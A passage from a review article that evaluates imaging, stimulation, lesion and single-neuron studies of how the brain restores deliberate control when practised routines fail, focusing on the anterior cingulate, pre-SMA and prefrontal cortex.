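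The false alarm rate was slightly lower in the memory version than in the other version (2.8% compared with 3.2%), although the researchers had expected it to be higher. The error-related negativity after false alarms averaged close to zero in the memory version, while its average peak in the other version ranged from about 11 to 19 microvolts over the session.

Curley and colleagues propose that remembering the target keeps control active before the lines appear, which prevents some mistakes and leaves less conflict afterwards. They built computer models of both versions, in which conflict between pressing and not pressing regulated control. The models' response times and error signals were similar to people's. The evidence for this match is limited because it consists mainly of finding no significant difference between the two, and a test can miss a real difference. If the proposal is right,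 a small error signal can occur when control is already active. The surgeons who planned to slow down at a difficult point might then show little response when they reached it.

### Errors during surgical suturing

Surgical tasks last longer than a key press, so there is more time for deliberate control to follow a mistake. In *Error-related brain state analysis using electroencephalography in conjunction with functional near-infrared spectroscopy*, Walia, Fu and colleagues (2022) recorded brain activity in nine experts and 13 medical students as they stitched and tied knots inside a training box, watching their instruments through a camera. The experts were surgeons and trainee surgeons with more than a year's experience of keyhole techniques. The researchers examined the ten seconds after a person dropped the needle or inserted it in the wrong place.

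Researchers combined scalp electrodes with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light into the head to estimate changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. The optical method locates activity better than the electrodes do, but blood oxygen takes several seconds to respond, and the method can't measure deep regions well.

The electrical recordings, which were usable for eight of the experts, contained six recurring patterns across the scalp. After mistakes, one pattern was present about half the time in the experts but only a fifth of the time in the novices. Earlier research had linked a similar pattern to shifting attention. Another pattern, which the researchers associate with exploration, was present 14% of the time in the novices and did not occur in the experts. In the optical recordings, the experts had activity in parts of the left frontal lobe and reduced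 activity in areas for movement and touch. The novices had more widespread activity in frontal, parietal and movement areas.

Walia and colleagues interpret this as voluntary attention in the experts and involuntary attention in the novices. That would fit a return of deliberate control after mistakes, but the same brain region can be involved in many mental processes, so its activity does not show that attention was voluntary. The paper also reports that the difference in patterns between experts and novices was significant but prints a p value of 0.338, which appears to be a mistake because it does not fit the other figures given for the test.

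The two groups also tended to make different mistakes. The experts mostly put the needle in the wrong place and stopped as soon as they saw it come out, so some of the differences in brain activity may reflect the kind of mistake rather than the level of skill. Ten seconds is also long enough to notice a mistake, decide what to do and start repairing it, so averaging brain activity over that period mixes the decision with the hand movements that followed.

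## Brain imaging of practised tasks that become new or demand attention

Brain scanners are much better than scalp electrodes at showing where activity changes, but worse at showing when. Positron emission tomography (PET) uses a radioactive tracer to measure blood flow, typically averaged over about a minute. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which peak about five seconds after the event that caused them. Scans can therefore identify regions that become active again when a practised task changes, but they can't easily show whether the activity began in time to affect the response.

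### New words for a practised task

Raichle, Fiez and colleagues (1994), in *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning*, used PET to scan people as they looked at nouns and said a suitable verb for each, such as "hit" for "hammer". In a comparison task, people read the nouns aloud. At first, naming verbs produced more activity than reading in the anterior cingulate, the left prefrontal cortex, part of the left temporal lobe and the right side of the cerebellum. After less than 15 minutes of practice, activity in all these areas had fallen so far that people seemed to use the same circuits for both tasks. The change reversed when people were given a new list of nouns.

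Petersen and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of practice on the functional anatomy of task performance*, reviewed these results alongside scans of people learning to trace a maze. In both tasks, practice moved activity from some regions to others. The paper compares the regions active early on to scaffolding, which helps a person cope with new demands until practice has stored the skill elsewhere. The scaffolding for naming verbs involved the left frontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, while the scaffolding for the maze involved the right premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, and the right parietal cortex.

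Schumacher, Hendricks and D'Esposito (2005) describe a simpler rival theory, in which the same processes handle both new and practised tasks and become more efficient with practice. Imaging studies have given some support to each theory. If the simpler theory is right, activity that returns with new material may come from a process that never stopped and now has more to do.

Simpson and colleagues (2001), in *Emotion-induced changes in human medial prefrontal cortex*, used the verb task to study blood flow in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Blood flow was lower when people read nouns aloud or named verbs for the first time than when they only looked at the nouns. Practice reduced it further, and the reduction was closely related to how much faster people became. With a new list, people slowed down and blood flow rose to its earlier level, still lower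 than when they only looked at the nouns.

In a separate behavioural experiment, heart rates and self-reports indicated that the unpractised task made people anxious. The anxiety decreased with practice and returned with a new list. Some of the brain activity that returns with new material may therefore reflect worry about the task rather than control of the response.

*Novelty modulates human striatal activation and prefrontal–striatal effective connectivity* reports similar differences between new and practised material. Its 74 participants performed a memory task with items that were either new or practised before the scan. They answered correctly 82% of the time with new items and 93% with practised ones. New items produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex), the anterior cingulate and the anterior insula (cortex hidden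 in a deep fold at the side of the brain).

*fMRI Guided rTMS Evidence for Reduced Left Prefrontal Involvement after Task Practice* also reports less activity after practice in frontal and parietal areas and in the insula on both sides. In three other regions, the new task had pushed activity below its resting level and practice brought it closer to rest, so these regions seemed to become more active. Comparing new and practised tasks can therefore be misleading unless researchers also know how active each region is at rest.

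### Why a new list is hard to interpret

None of these experiments shows that a signal triggered the return of control. Practice with a fixed list teaches people particular answers, so someone who has said "hit" for "hammer" several times can remember it but has no stored answer for "ladder" when it first appears. The brain may use control for every unpractised noun and stop only once the noun is familiar. A new list would then produce frontal activity just because it was unpractised, even if nothing in the brain had detected a failed routine.

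A reserve could still produce the result. In Soar, for example, a noun without a stored answer would cause an impasse and start a search. But the brain might start searching for a verb every time and stop as soon as memory supplied one, so the search would be short for practised nouns and longer for new ones. The slower process in Hardwick and colleagues' model of habit also starts every time. A PET scan that averages over many nouns would look much the same either way.

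A study of mirror reading helps to explain the effect of a new list. In *The neural basis of task switching changes with skill acquisition*, Jimura, Cazalis and colleagues (2014) used fMRI to scan 14 people before and after three training sessions in reading mirror-reversed text. During the scans, people saw single words, some normal and some reversed, and decided whether each named something living. The average time to read a training passage fell from 245 seconds in the first session to 157 in the third.

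The extra frontal and parietal activity for reversed words fell after training even though the second scan used none of the words from the first, so new words alone did not restore it. Practice with reversed words had taught people a skill they could apply to any word, whereas practice at naming verbs may have taught them mainly which verb went with which noun. The new list in the verb task probably restored activity because people had no learned answers for it, whether or not they noticed a change in the task.

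Faster reading may explain part of the decrease, because a brain region that is active for less time produces a smaller signal. Jimura and colleagues adjusted for differences in response time between trials, but they note that this does not remove effects related to differences in average speed between conditions.

### Attention to a practised task

Researchers can avoid the problem of new material by keeping the practised material the same and changing how people attend to it. In a 1997 PET study by Markus Jueptner and colleagues, volunteers learned a sequence of eight finger movements by trial and error and practised until they could perform it automatically. In the scanner, they performed the sequence automatically, performed it while thinking about each next movement, or learned a new one.

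The dorsal prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate were active while people learned a new sequence of movements but not while they performed a practised one automatically. When people paid attention to the practised sequence, the left dorsal prefrontal cortex and the right anterior cingulate became active again. Novelty can't explain this, because people had already practised every movement. Both regions were still less active than during new learning, when people also had to try out movements, check the results and remember what had worked.

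The researchers told people to attend, so the experiment does not test detection. Thinking about the next movement may also be a second task. Some of the brain activity could, for instance, come from silently rehearsing the sequence and not influence the fingers.

Kubler, Dixon and Garavan (2006), in *Automaticity and re-establishment of executive control, an fMRI study*, trained people for about three hours on a visual search task, until their performance met set criteria for being automatic. Much of the cortex was active early in practice, and activity in all the frontal areas decreased as people improved. When the task then required them to take back control, with the same stimuli, only parts of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the parietal cortex became specifically active again.

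Unpractised stimuli can't explain this result either. The returning activity was much less widespread than the activity at the start of practice, so people who take back deliberate control of a skill do not seem to become beginners again. Activity did not return in the anterior cingulate, although it had in the finger movement experiment. The tasks may really differ in this respect, or the cingulate activity may have been too brief or too weak to detect.

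### Changed rules and devalued rewards

Reversing a practised rule is another way to make people override a habit. In 1993 Tomáš Paus and colleagues used PET to scan people as they responded with their eyes, hands or voice, sometimes by a well-practised rule and sometimes by its reverse. Reversing the rule increased activity in the anterior cingulate, in a different part for each kind of response. Merriam (2001) notes that imaging studies of competing responses had consistently found activity in this region.

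Reversing a rule only partly solves the problem of new material, because the links between the familiar stimuli and responses are new. Extra activity could therefore come from using an unpractised link rather than from overcoming the old one.

A 2026 experiment addressed this by applying the same change to strong and weak habits. In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, 33 people trained for three days to press one of two buttons for each of four pictures. The correct button earned gold or a diamond, worth 100 points, and the other earned a coin worth 5. Two of the pictures appeared 3.5 times as often as the others during the first two days. In the scanner, the researchers then made either gold or diamonds worthless, so people had to switch to the button that earned a coin.

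Switching was equally new for both kinds of picture, so differences in brain activity between them should depend on the strength of the habit. Switching produced more activity in movement and premotor areas and in the left parietal cortex for the heavily trained pictures. For the less trained pictures, it produced more activity in the right lower prefrontal cortex and the caudate, part of the striatum. Overriding a stronger habit therefore did not simply increase prefrontal activity.

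Activity related to how much switching slowed people down was stronger for heavily trained pictures in the left premotor cortex, the right parietal cortex, part of the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the middle of the cingulate. These regions might help to overcome the habit, or they might be active for longer just because the response takes longer. Another part of the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex showed the opposite pattern.

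Overriding a habit sometimes means withholding a response, which Rafei and colleagues point out makes different demands from quickly choosing another one. Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, studied failures to withhold a response, which they call slips of action. Twenty-three people learned which of two keys to press for each of six boxes to collect the fruit inside. After 144 training trials, people lost points for collecting two of the six fruits instead of earning them, and the pair changed from one block to the next. They had 1.5 seconds to press the usual key or, if the box held one of those two fruits, to press nothing.

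Most of them did this well, with a median of 5 slips in 72 chances (about 7%), though one person made 47. This result is probably weak evidence about strong habits, because training was short and the researchers had explained the test thoroughly.

The anterior cingulate, the insula and nearby frontal areas were more active when a box held a fruit to avoid than when people pressed a key for a fruit they wanted. People usually pressed a key only in the second case, so the difference could reflect movement as well as control. Watson and colleagues therefore compared correct presses with slips, in which people pressed for a fruit they should have avoided, in the 16 people who had made at least four slips. The insula, the premotor cortex and the paracingulate gyrus, a fold next to the anterior cingulate, were again more active during slips. Regions linked to control can therefore be active even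 when control fails.

The paracingulate gyrus was also more active when people correctly pressed for fruits that had kept their value in blocks where other fruits had not, than in blocks where every fruit had. Watson and colleagues suggest that people were monitoring for problems throughout the blocks in which some fruits lost them points. If so, this part of the control system was active even on trials that people could have done by habit.

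Other evidence goes against a simple link between devalued rewards and control. Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, taught 41 people which shapes went with which fictional currencies and, separately, which buttons earned each currency. Seeing a currency's shape made people press its button more often. The researchers then made one currency worthless. Based on the expected value of control theory, they predicted that its shape would now produce more activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate, because people would have to suppress a response that no longer earned anything of value.

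The shape did lose its influence on what people pressed, but activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate fell. Eder and colleagues published their prediction and had their plan peer-reviewed before collecting data, so the result is hard to dismiss as selective analysis. Perhaps people no longer felt tempted to press the button when they saw the shape, and so had nothing to suppress. They had also learned the shapes and buttons separately, so the experiment did not involve a heavily practised response to a particular shape. It nevertheless shows that people can stop following a cue without extra activity in this region.

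### Conflict on one trial and control on the next

The conflict-monitoring theory predicts that the anterior cingulate responds to conflict and that prefrontal control then increases. Kerns, Cohen and colleagues (2004), in *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, tested this with fMRI in 23 people doing a Stroop task, with a new word every three seconds. When word and colour disagreed, people responded 56 milliseconds faster if the previous trial's word and colour had also disagreed than if they had matched.

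Earlier experiments had left open whether the adjustment came only from seeing the same stimulus twice. Kerns and colleagues excluded every trial that repeated the previous word or colour, and the adjustment remained. This also makes it harder to attribute the adjustment to learning about one particular item, as Blais and colleagues proposed for other Stroop effects.

The scans fitted the prediction. When the anterior cingulate was more active on a trial with conflict, people responded faster if the next trial also had conflict. When it was more active during an error, they slowed down more afterwards. Anterior cingulate activity also predicted activity in part of the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on the next trial, and that area was more active when people adjusted their behaviour more.

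The evidence was weaker for errors than for conflict. A whole-brain search found no region whose activity was significantly related to slowing after errors. The relation appeared only when the researchers looked at the prefrontal area they had already identified from conflict trials.

A general rise in alertness could have increased activity in both regions without one influencing the other. Kerns and colleagues therefore removed the variation that the two regions shared with a task-related area in the left temporal lobe, and the correlation remained. They acknowledge that another, unidentified region could still influence both.

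Hendrick, Ide and colleagues (2010), in *Dissociable Processes of Cognitive Control during Error and Non-Error Conflicts*, looked for the same sequence in 60 people doing a stop-signal task. People pressed a button when a circle appeared, but had to hold back on the quarter of trials when an "X" soon replaced it. The computer kept adjusting the delay before the "X" so that they held back successfully about half the time.

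Some people had a larger response than others in the medial frontal area that includes the anterior cingulate when they stopped successfully. These people also tended to have a larger increase in right lateral prefrontal activity when one stop trial followed another (r = 0.53). But responses in the right visual cortex (0.56), left insula (0.54) and left parietal cortex (0.51) correlated with that increase about as strongly, and further analysis found no sign that these links passed through the medial frontal area. After failures to stop, later prefrontal activity was most strongly related to responses in the insula and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain.

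These results cast doubt on a special role for the anterior cingulate but do not directly contradict Kerns and colleagues. Hendrick and colleagues compared people with one another, so they did not test whether stronger activity on one trial led the same person to use more control on the next. A successful stop also has no response time, so they could not measure whether people used more control after a stop trial and had to assume it.

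### What prompted people to use control

The experiments differ in whether people had practised the material and in how they learned that they needed more control:

| Experiment | Had people practised the material? | What prompted control? |
|---|---|---|
| Raichle and colleagues | Not the new list | Nouns without a practised answer |
| Jimura and colleagues | The skill, but not the words | The look of a reversed word |
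| Jueptner and colleagues | Yes | An instruction to attend |
| Watson and colleagues | Yes | A notice before each block |
| Kerns and colleagues | Yes | Conflict or an error during the task |

In studies that used familiar material, researchers usually told people what had changed. The Stroop experiment comes closer to testing detection, because the conflict arises during the task. But people know from the start that the words and colours may not match, and the rule never changes.

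Few scanning experiments combine a familiar scene, an unannounced change and the need for a new response, as the commuter's no-entry street does. The detour studies that Spiers and Gilbert reviewed are among the closest, since people unexpectedly found a known route blocked. Even in those studies, some of the brain activity may come from working out an unpractised route rather than from the signal that started the process.

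*Anterior Prefrontal Contributions to Implicit Attention Control* (Pollmann, 2012) discusses visual search experiments in which people learned regularities in the layout of a display without realising it. When the regularities stopped holding, activity changed at the very front of the prefrontal cortex. The brain seems to have detected that a learned pattern had failed without the person being aware of it. Prefrontal activity alone therefore does not show that someone has returned to deliberate control.

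### From an active region to a mental process

Reverse inference means using activity in a brain region to work out what a person was doing mentally. Its reliability depends on how often the region is active for other reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all tasks require deliberate control, and that a region is active in 90% of those tasks and 60% of the others. Activity in the region then raises the probability of deliberate control only from 50% to 60%. If the region were active in just 10% of the other tasks, the probability would rise to 90%.

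Activity in the anterior cingulate is relatively weak evidence for any one mental process. Kerns and colleagues point out that the region also responds to pain, and that they studied only a small part of it. Watson and colleagues say their results fit both the view that the region monitors conflict and the view that it compares possible actions. The Stroop experiment supports a stronger inference than most, because activity predicted what people did next.

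The regions that become active again resemble those active in many demanding tasks. Parts of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex, the insula and the medial frontal cortex appear repeatedly in the experiments on memory, stopping and mirror reading. These areas fit the core that Assem and colleagues mapped. But averaging over a group can make neighbouring areas look like one region, because their exact positions vary from person to person.

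Brain activity also differed between tasks. Verbs and mazes involved different scaffolding, and Jimura and colleagues found that the direction of a switch mattered too. Before training, switching from normal to reversed words increased activity in medial frontal areas, including the pre-supplementary motor area (a region involved in replacing a habitual action) and the anterior cingulate. Switching back to normal words increased activity in the right lateral frontal cortex. Each direction also involved parietal areas, but the two sets of regions did not overlap. With only 14 people, the scans may have missed weaker activity that both directions shared.

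Training reduced activity for reading reversed words across many frontal and parietal areas, but it reduced activity for switching to those words only in the putamen, another part of the striatum. Practice may therefore affect control of a task and control of the switch to it separately.

Researchers could test for a general reserve more directly by training the same people on several unrelated tasks, disrupting each task without warning, and checking whether the same areas of each person's brain became active every time. Even if they did, those areas might not be necessary for recovering from the disruption, so researchers also study the effects of brain damage and stimulation.

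## Brain damage, stimulation and recordings from single neurons

Researchers stimulate or silence a brain region, or study people who have lost it to illness or surgery, to find out whether people need it to abandon a routine. Electrodes placed inside the brain can also show whether individual cells responded before an action or only after it.

### Monkeys that have to ignore a repeated colour

Masaki Isoda and Okihide Hikosaka published the most direct experiment of this kind in 2007 and explained it in *Brain mechanisms for switching from automatic to controlled eye movements* (Hikosaka and Isoda, 2008). A rhesus monkey looked at a point in the middle of a screen. After a second, a pink target and a yellow target appeared, one on each side, with the sides assigned at random. The central point then turned pink or yellow, and the monkey had to look at the target of the same colour.

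The central point kept the same colour for one to ten trials and then changed. Because the colour usually repeated, the monkeys tended to prepare to look at the previous colour before they saw the cue. On the first trial after a change, they were slower and made more mistakes, and most of the mistakes came when they moved their eyes too soon. They did better than chance only when they waited at least 213 milliseconds after the cue. Hardwick and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, who pressed the old key when they had too little time to prepare.

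Hikosaka and Isoda recorded from cells in the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Fifty cells responded selectively when the colour changed. Most of these responses depended on direction; 26 cells, for example, fired only when the monkey had to switch its gaze to the side opposite the cell's hemisphere. On average, activity on switch and repeat trials began to differ 155 milliseconds after the cue, which was 58 milliseconds before the monkeys' choices improved.

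The cells also fired when the monkeys failed to switch, but only after the eyes had moved to the wrong target. So the brain also registered the change on those trials, but too late to switch.

The researchers then passed a small electric current through the pre-SMA on half of the switch trials. The monkeys chose correctly more often, because slower correct eye movements replaced fast wrong ones. The current helped with switches in both directions, so it was not just pushing the eyes to one side. This result is good evidence that activity in the pre-SMA can cause a successful switch. However, anything that briefly held the eyes still might have helped, since a monkey that waits has more time to use the cue.

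In a second task, only one target appeared, and the monkey had to look at it if its colour matched the cue and keep still otherwise. Some of the switch cells fired when the monkey had to keep still, some when it had to look, and some in both cases. Cells linked to keeping still tended to fire earlier. Hikosaka and Isoda conclude that the pre-SMA first blocks the habitual movement and then strengthens the alternative. They suggest that the blocking signal travels through the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. They found similar cells there, which fired slightly later than those in the pre-SMA but still before behaviour changed. Some of these cells seemed to promote movement, which the researchers had not predicted from their proposed circuit.

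The habit in this experiment was automatic only in a weak sense. The monkeys tended to look at a colour that had been correct for at most ten trials in a row, whereas people practise driving or typing for years. The monkeys also knew the alternative well and had to switch every few trials, so switching was a practised part of the task.

### Switching on a cue and switching after a bad result

Hikosaka and Isoda (2010), in *Switching from automatic to controlled behavior*, distinguish two ways to leave a routine. In proactive switching, a cue prompts the change before anything goes wrong, as when the commuter sees the no-entry sign before turning. In retroactive switching, a bad result prompts the change, as when the commuter turns and meets an oncoming car. They argue that proactive switching depends on the pre-SMA and retroactive switching on the anterior cingulate.

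Proactive switching requires the animal or person to have learned what the cue means, as a driver must learn what a no-entry sign means before using it. We can therefore infer little from the pre-SMA experiment about situations that are new in every respect, where the first useful signal may be a failure.

The main evidence for the cingulate comes from an experiment Keisetsu Shima and Jun Tanji published in 1998. Monkeys could push or turn a handle, and one of the movements earned a full reward for several trials. The reward then shrank by 30% with each further correct response until the monkey tried the other movement. Some cingulate cells became active between the reduced reward and the switch. They stayed quiet after a full reward, and also when the monkey received less but repeated the same movement. When the researchers chemically silenced the area, the monkeys became worse at switching.

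This experiment resembles a routine failing without warning more closely than the colour task does, because no cue told the monkeys what to do. But they had only two movements to choose from and had already learned both.

Activity in cingulate cells can also be associated with better performance later. Michelet, Bioulac and colleagues (2009), in *Single Medial Prefrontal Neurons Cope with Error*, gave monkeys a task similar to the Stroop task. Some cells responded more strongly to a warning signal if the monkey had just made a mistake, and this stronger response was associated with a lower error rate. This is only a correlation, and a general increase in alertness could have caused both.

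Other areas can also detect conflict. Yao and Vanduffel (2024), in *Conflict detection and resolution in macaque frontal eye fields*, recorded from an area that helps to direct the eyes. In two monkeys, cells there responded to conflict about 100 milliseconds after the cue that caused it, only 20 to 30 milliseconds after their first response to the cue. At least for eye movements, the areas that select the action may detect conflict themselves, without a signal from a separate monitoring area.

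### Magnetic stimulation in people

Researchers can briefly disturb part of a person's brain with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head produces a weak electric current in the cortex underneath. *fMRI Guided rTMS Evidence for Reduced Left Prefrontal Involvement after Task Practice* used this method to compare new material with practised material. Nineteen people memorised a set of five consonants and then judged whether each of ten letters belonged to it. Some sets were new, and another was one they had practised for about 25 minutes, with 500 test letters. On stimulation runs, the coil delivered five pulses over half a second, starting just after each letter appeared.

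Pulses over the left prefrontal cortex made people miss more of the letters that belonged to the set, and the effect was larger for new sets than for the practised one. Pulses over the left parietal cortex also caused more misses, but the effect did not differ detectably between new sets and the practised one. Stimulating either area had no detectable effect on response speed or on accuracy for letters outside the set.

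The prefrontal result looks like evidence of a reserve, since disrupting the region did more harm when the material was unfamiliar. But people were less accurate with new sets even without real stimulation, so the pulses may have done more harm there just because the new sets were harder. The researchers also think the pulses interfered with access to the memorised letters, since disrupting attention or the control of responses should also have impaired judgements about letters outside the set. Practice may therefore have freed people from consulting short-term memory, which is a narrower change than no longer needing supervisory control.

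Activity at the stimulated parietal sites had fallen with practice, yet disturbing them did about as much harm as before. A region that shows less activity on a brain scan is not necessarily less important, although the parietal effects were small and a difference would have been hard to detect.

Studies of the pre-SMA in people have produced conflicting results on switching. Hikosaka and Isoda cite a 2002 experiment by Matthew Rushworth and colleagues, in which repeated pulses over the pre-SMA impaired performance when people had to switch tasks but not when they continued with the same one. Obeso, Robles and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociating the Role of the pre-SMA in Response Inhibition and Switching*, found no effect on switching. Their participants pressed a key for each left or right arrow. After an arrow in one direction, a cross sometimes appeared, which meant they should not press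 anything. An arrow in the other direction sometimes turned blue, which meant they should press the space bar instead. On half the trials, the researchers gave a single pulse 100 milliseconds after the stimulus, either over the right pre-SMA or, for comparison, over the top of the head.

| | No pulse | Pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to stop, pre-SMA | 253 ms | 282 ms |
| Time needed to stop, top of the head | 261 ms | 255 ms |
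| Extra time to switch, pre-SMA | 28 ms | 31 ms |
| Extra time to switch, top of the head | 23 ms | 26 ms |

Researchers estimate the stopping time from how late the cross can appear and still prevent a key press. Only the pulse over the pre-SMA lengthened this time. The pulse did not slow ordinary key presses, so a general lapse of attention is an unlikely explanation. A longer burst of stimulation over the right inferior frontal gyrus, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, also slowed stopping but had no detectable effect on switching.

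The two pre-SMA studies may not conflict. Rushworth and colleagues used a train of pulses, whereas Obeso and colleagues used a single pulse, which could have missed the moment when the region contributes to a switch. The extra time to switch also varied widely between people, and the analysis included only 14, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

Brain damage gives some support to a role in both. Nachev, Wydell and colleagues (2007), in *The role of the pre-supplementary motor area in the control of action*, tested a patient with a rare lesion that included the right pre-SMA. The patient had trouble cancelling planned movements on the side of the body opposite the lesion, especially when responses competed, but simple reactions were not delayed. *Human Medial Frontal Cortex Mediates Unconscious Inhibition of Voluntary Action* describes a patient, possibly the same person, who had difficulty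 switching quickly between plans but performed normally on a test of automatic inhibition, in which a picture shown too briefly to notice affects the next response. Damage to the pre-SMA can therefore impair deliberate changes of plan without weakening every process that suppresses movement.

### Damage to the frontal lobes

Patients with frontal lobe damage often have trouble breaking from a routine. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and must work out the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". After a run of correct answers, the examiner changes the rule without saying so. In 1963 Brenda Milner reported that patients who had lost part of the dorsolateral frontal cortex in epilepsy surgery often kept sorting by the old rule despite repeatedly hearing that they were wrong, which psychologists call perseveration.

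Other patients are unusually distractible. In the 1980s the neurologist François Lhermitte described people with frontal damage who picked up and used whatever objects he placed in front of them, without being asked. A loss of Norman and Shallice's supervisor would explain both problems, because the strongest schema would then control behavior, whether its strength came from recent use or from an object in view.

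Card sorting is one of the few tests in which the rule changes without warning, so it is closer to the commuter's road than most of the imaging experiments are. But patients have practised the old rule for only a few minutes. They can also fail for several reasons, such as forgetting the last answer or not working out a new rule, and frontal injuries are often large enough to affect several of the abilities involved.

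The Stroop task tests whether people can override reading, a much stronger habit. Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*, studied it in 176 patients with damage to one part of the brain. Patients with left frontal damage did worse than those with damage to the right frontal lobe or the back of the brain. A more detailed analysis linked poor performance to damage in left lateral frontal areas and found no sign that performance depended on the anterior cingulate.

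The same analysis did find that medial frontal damage, including damage to the cingulate, affected performance on a test in which people list words beginning with a given letter. The method could therefore have detected a large effect of cingulate damage on the Stroop task if there had been one.

In an earlier lesion study, Gläscher and colleagues (2012) found a bigger role for the cingulate. They mapped the damage that impaired several control tasks, including the Stroop and card sorting tests, and found that these tasks depended on a network that included both the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate. The tasks also shared a factor related to switching between rules, which the researchers linked to the front part of the cingulate. This shared factor is evidence for a general capacity, and it contrasts with the weak correlations between tests that led Shallice and Burgess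 to divide the supervisor. The two lesion studies conflict on whether the cingulate is part of that capacity.

### Is the anterior cingulate necessary?

If the anterior cingulate signals the need for control, damage to it should impair responses to conflict and errors. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this in 2005 with four patients who had damage to the dorsal anterior cingulate. The patients had no more than the usual trouble with conflicting Stroop words, and they adjusted normally when the amount of conflict changed. They also slowed down after errors and could favour speed or accuracy when asked. Fellows and Farah concluded that the region is not necessary for cognitive control.

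A later study found a more specific problem with the speed of correcting errors. Modirrousta and Fellows (2008), in *Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex Plays a Necessary Role in Rapid Error Prediction*, tested five patients with damage centred on this region and 19 healthy people on the flanker task. The patients again slowed down after mistakes. When asked to correct their errors, they corrected 66%, almost the same as the healthy group's 68%, but they took an average of 709 milliseconds to do so, compared with 223 milliseconds for the healthy group.

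A memory task suggested why. People pressed one key if they were certain of an answer and another if they were only somewhat certain. Healthy people chose the less certain key for 70% of their wrong answers, whereas patients did so for 14%. Only three patients and four healthy people made enough errors for this comparison. Still, both results suggest that the region provides an early warning of mistakes, and that people without it can notice them in some slower way. This fits the studies of pianists whose brain activity changed before they played a wrong note.

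Sheth, Mian and colleagues (2012), in *Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neurons Mediate Ongoing Behavioral Adaptation*, tested six patients with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder before and after a cingulotomy destroyed a small part of their dorsal anterior cingulate. During surgery, the patients looked at three digits and pressed a button to report the one that differed from the other two. For "212", the answer is 1, which requires the left button, but the 1 is in the middle and 2 is also a possible answer. For "100", nothing interferes with the answer.

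The researchers recorded from 59 cells before making the lesion. The cells that responded to the digits fired more when there was more interference, and their activity rose faster when the previous trial had also contained interference. After a trial with interference, patients also responded faster to another difficult trial and more slowly to an easy one.

Four patients did the task again immediately after the operation. Their error rate was 1.3%, compared with 1.4% before. Their average speed had not changed, and difficult trials still took longer than easy ones. But the previous trial no longer affected their speed.

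This looks like strong support for the conflict-monitoring theory. The main weaknesses are that the study had few patients and no comparison group that repeated the task without a lesion. Practice or the strain of surgery could have reduced the adjustment, although either might be expected to change average speed too.

Timing may explain why Fellows and Farah found so little. Sheth and colleagues tested people within the same operation, before the brain had time to adapt. The patients in Modirrousta and Fellows's study had suffered strokes six months to 11 years earlier. Other regions might have taken over the adjustment in that time. The lesions also differed in size and position.

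Cipolotti and colleagues argue that their Stroop result counts against the theory even if the cingulate only adjusts control, because losing that adjustment should still lower the overall score. The cingulotomy results suggest otherwise. Those patients lost the adjustment and did the task as well as before, so an overall score could easily miss the loss. But a mechanism that people can lose without performing any worse is a poor candidate for a reserve that helps them when routine fails. It may matter more in tasks where mistakes are frequent or conditions change greatly, which neither study tested.

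### Cells that respond to errors and conflict

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with epilepsy to find where seizures begin, which also lets researchers record from individual cells. In *Single-Neuron Correlates of Error Monitoring and Post-Error Adjustments*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2019) recorded from such patients during a Stroop task. Some cells in the pre-SMA and the dorsal anterior cingulate responded when the patients made a mistake, even though nobody told them they had. The response appeared first in the pre-SMA and about 50 milliseconds later in the cingulate. On individual trials, it varied with the error-related negativity, a voltage that the researchers recorded inside the brain. In *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates*, Fu, Sajad and colleagues review similar cells in people and monkeys and conclude that these cells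 generate the voltage.

In the cingulate, a closer match between the cells' firing and the voltage predicted greater slowing on the next trial. Fu's doctoral thesis, *Representations of Action Monitoring and Cognitive Control by Single Neurons*, reports no such relation in the pre-SMA. The pre-SMA may therefore register an error first, while the cingulate is more involved in what follows. But slowing after an error often does not improve accuracy, so these recordings do not show that the cells improved control.

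*The geometry of domain-general performance monitoring in the human medial frontal cortex* (2022), also from Fu's group, reports the best test of whether such cells are general-purpose. The researchers recorded while patients performed the Stroop task and the three-digit task. Some cells responded to errors, some to conflict, and some to how likely conflict was. In each group, some cells responded in only one task and others in both, and the two kinds were mixed in the same brain areas.

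A mix of general and task-specific conflict signals allows the brain to use the same activity in two ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conflict adds five impulses per second to cell A in both tasks, and five to cell B only in the Stroop task. A region that receives input from A alone can detect conflict in either task, which could trigger a general increase in effort. A region that receives input from both cells can also distinguish between the tasks, which could help to select a specific adjustment.

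Fu told the magazine Cosmos that most of the cells became active only after a decision or action was complete, which suggests that they evaluate actions rather than choose them. The recordings are therefore evidence for general monitoring, but they do not show that one general mechanism then intervenes.

Other recordings showed less overlap between tasks. A 2024 review titled *Cognitive Control* describes a study that measured electrical activity inside the brain during three conflict tasks. The researchers could identify conflict within each task, but the activity pattern that identified it in one task did not identify it in the others. This method combines the activity of many cells, so it might miss a minority that respond in every task. The three tasks may also have had less in common than the two that Fu and colleagues used. *Multiple partially overlapping neural modules orchestrate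 conflict processing* (2026) favours an intermediate arrangement, in which different kinds of conflict share some processes but not others.

A cell that responds in both of Fu's tasks is only limited evidence of a general process, because the two tasks are alike. In both, the person already knows the rule and must respond quickly to a simple display while ignoring a misleading part of it. A driver who has to find a new route may need quite different processes.

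### Comparing the results with the five conditions

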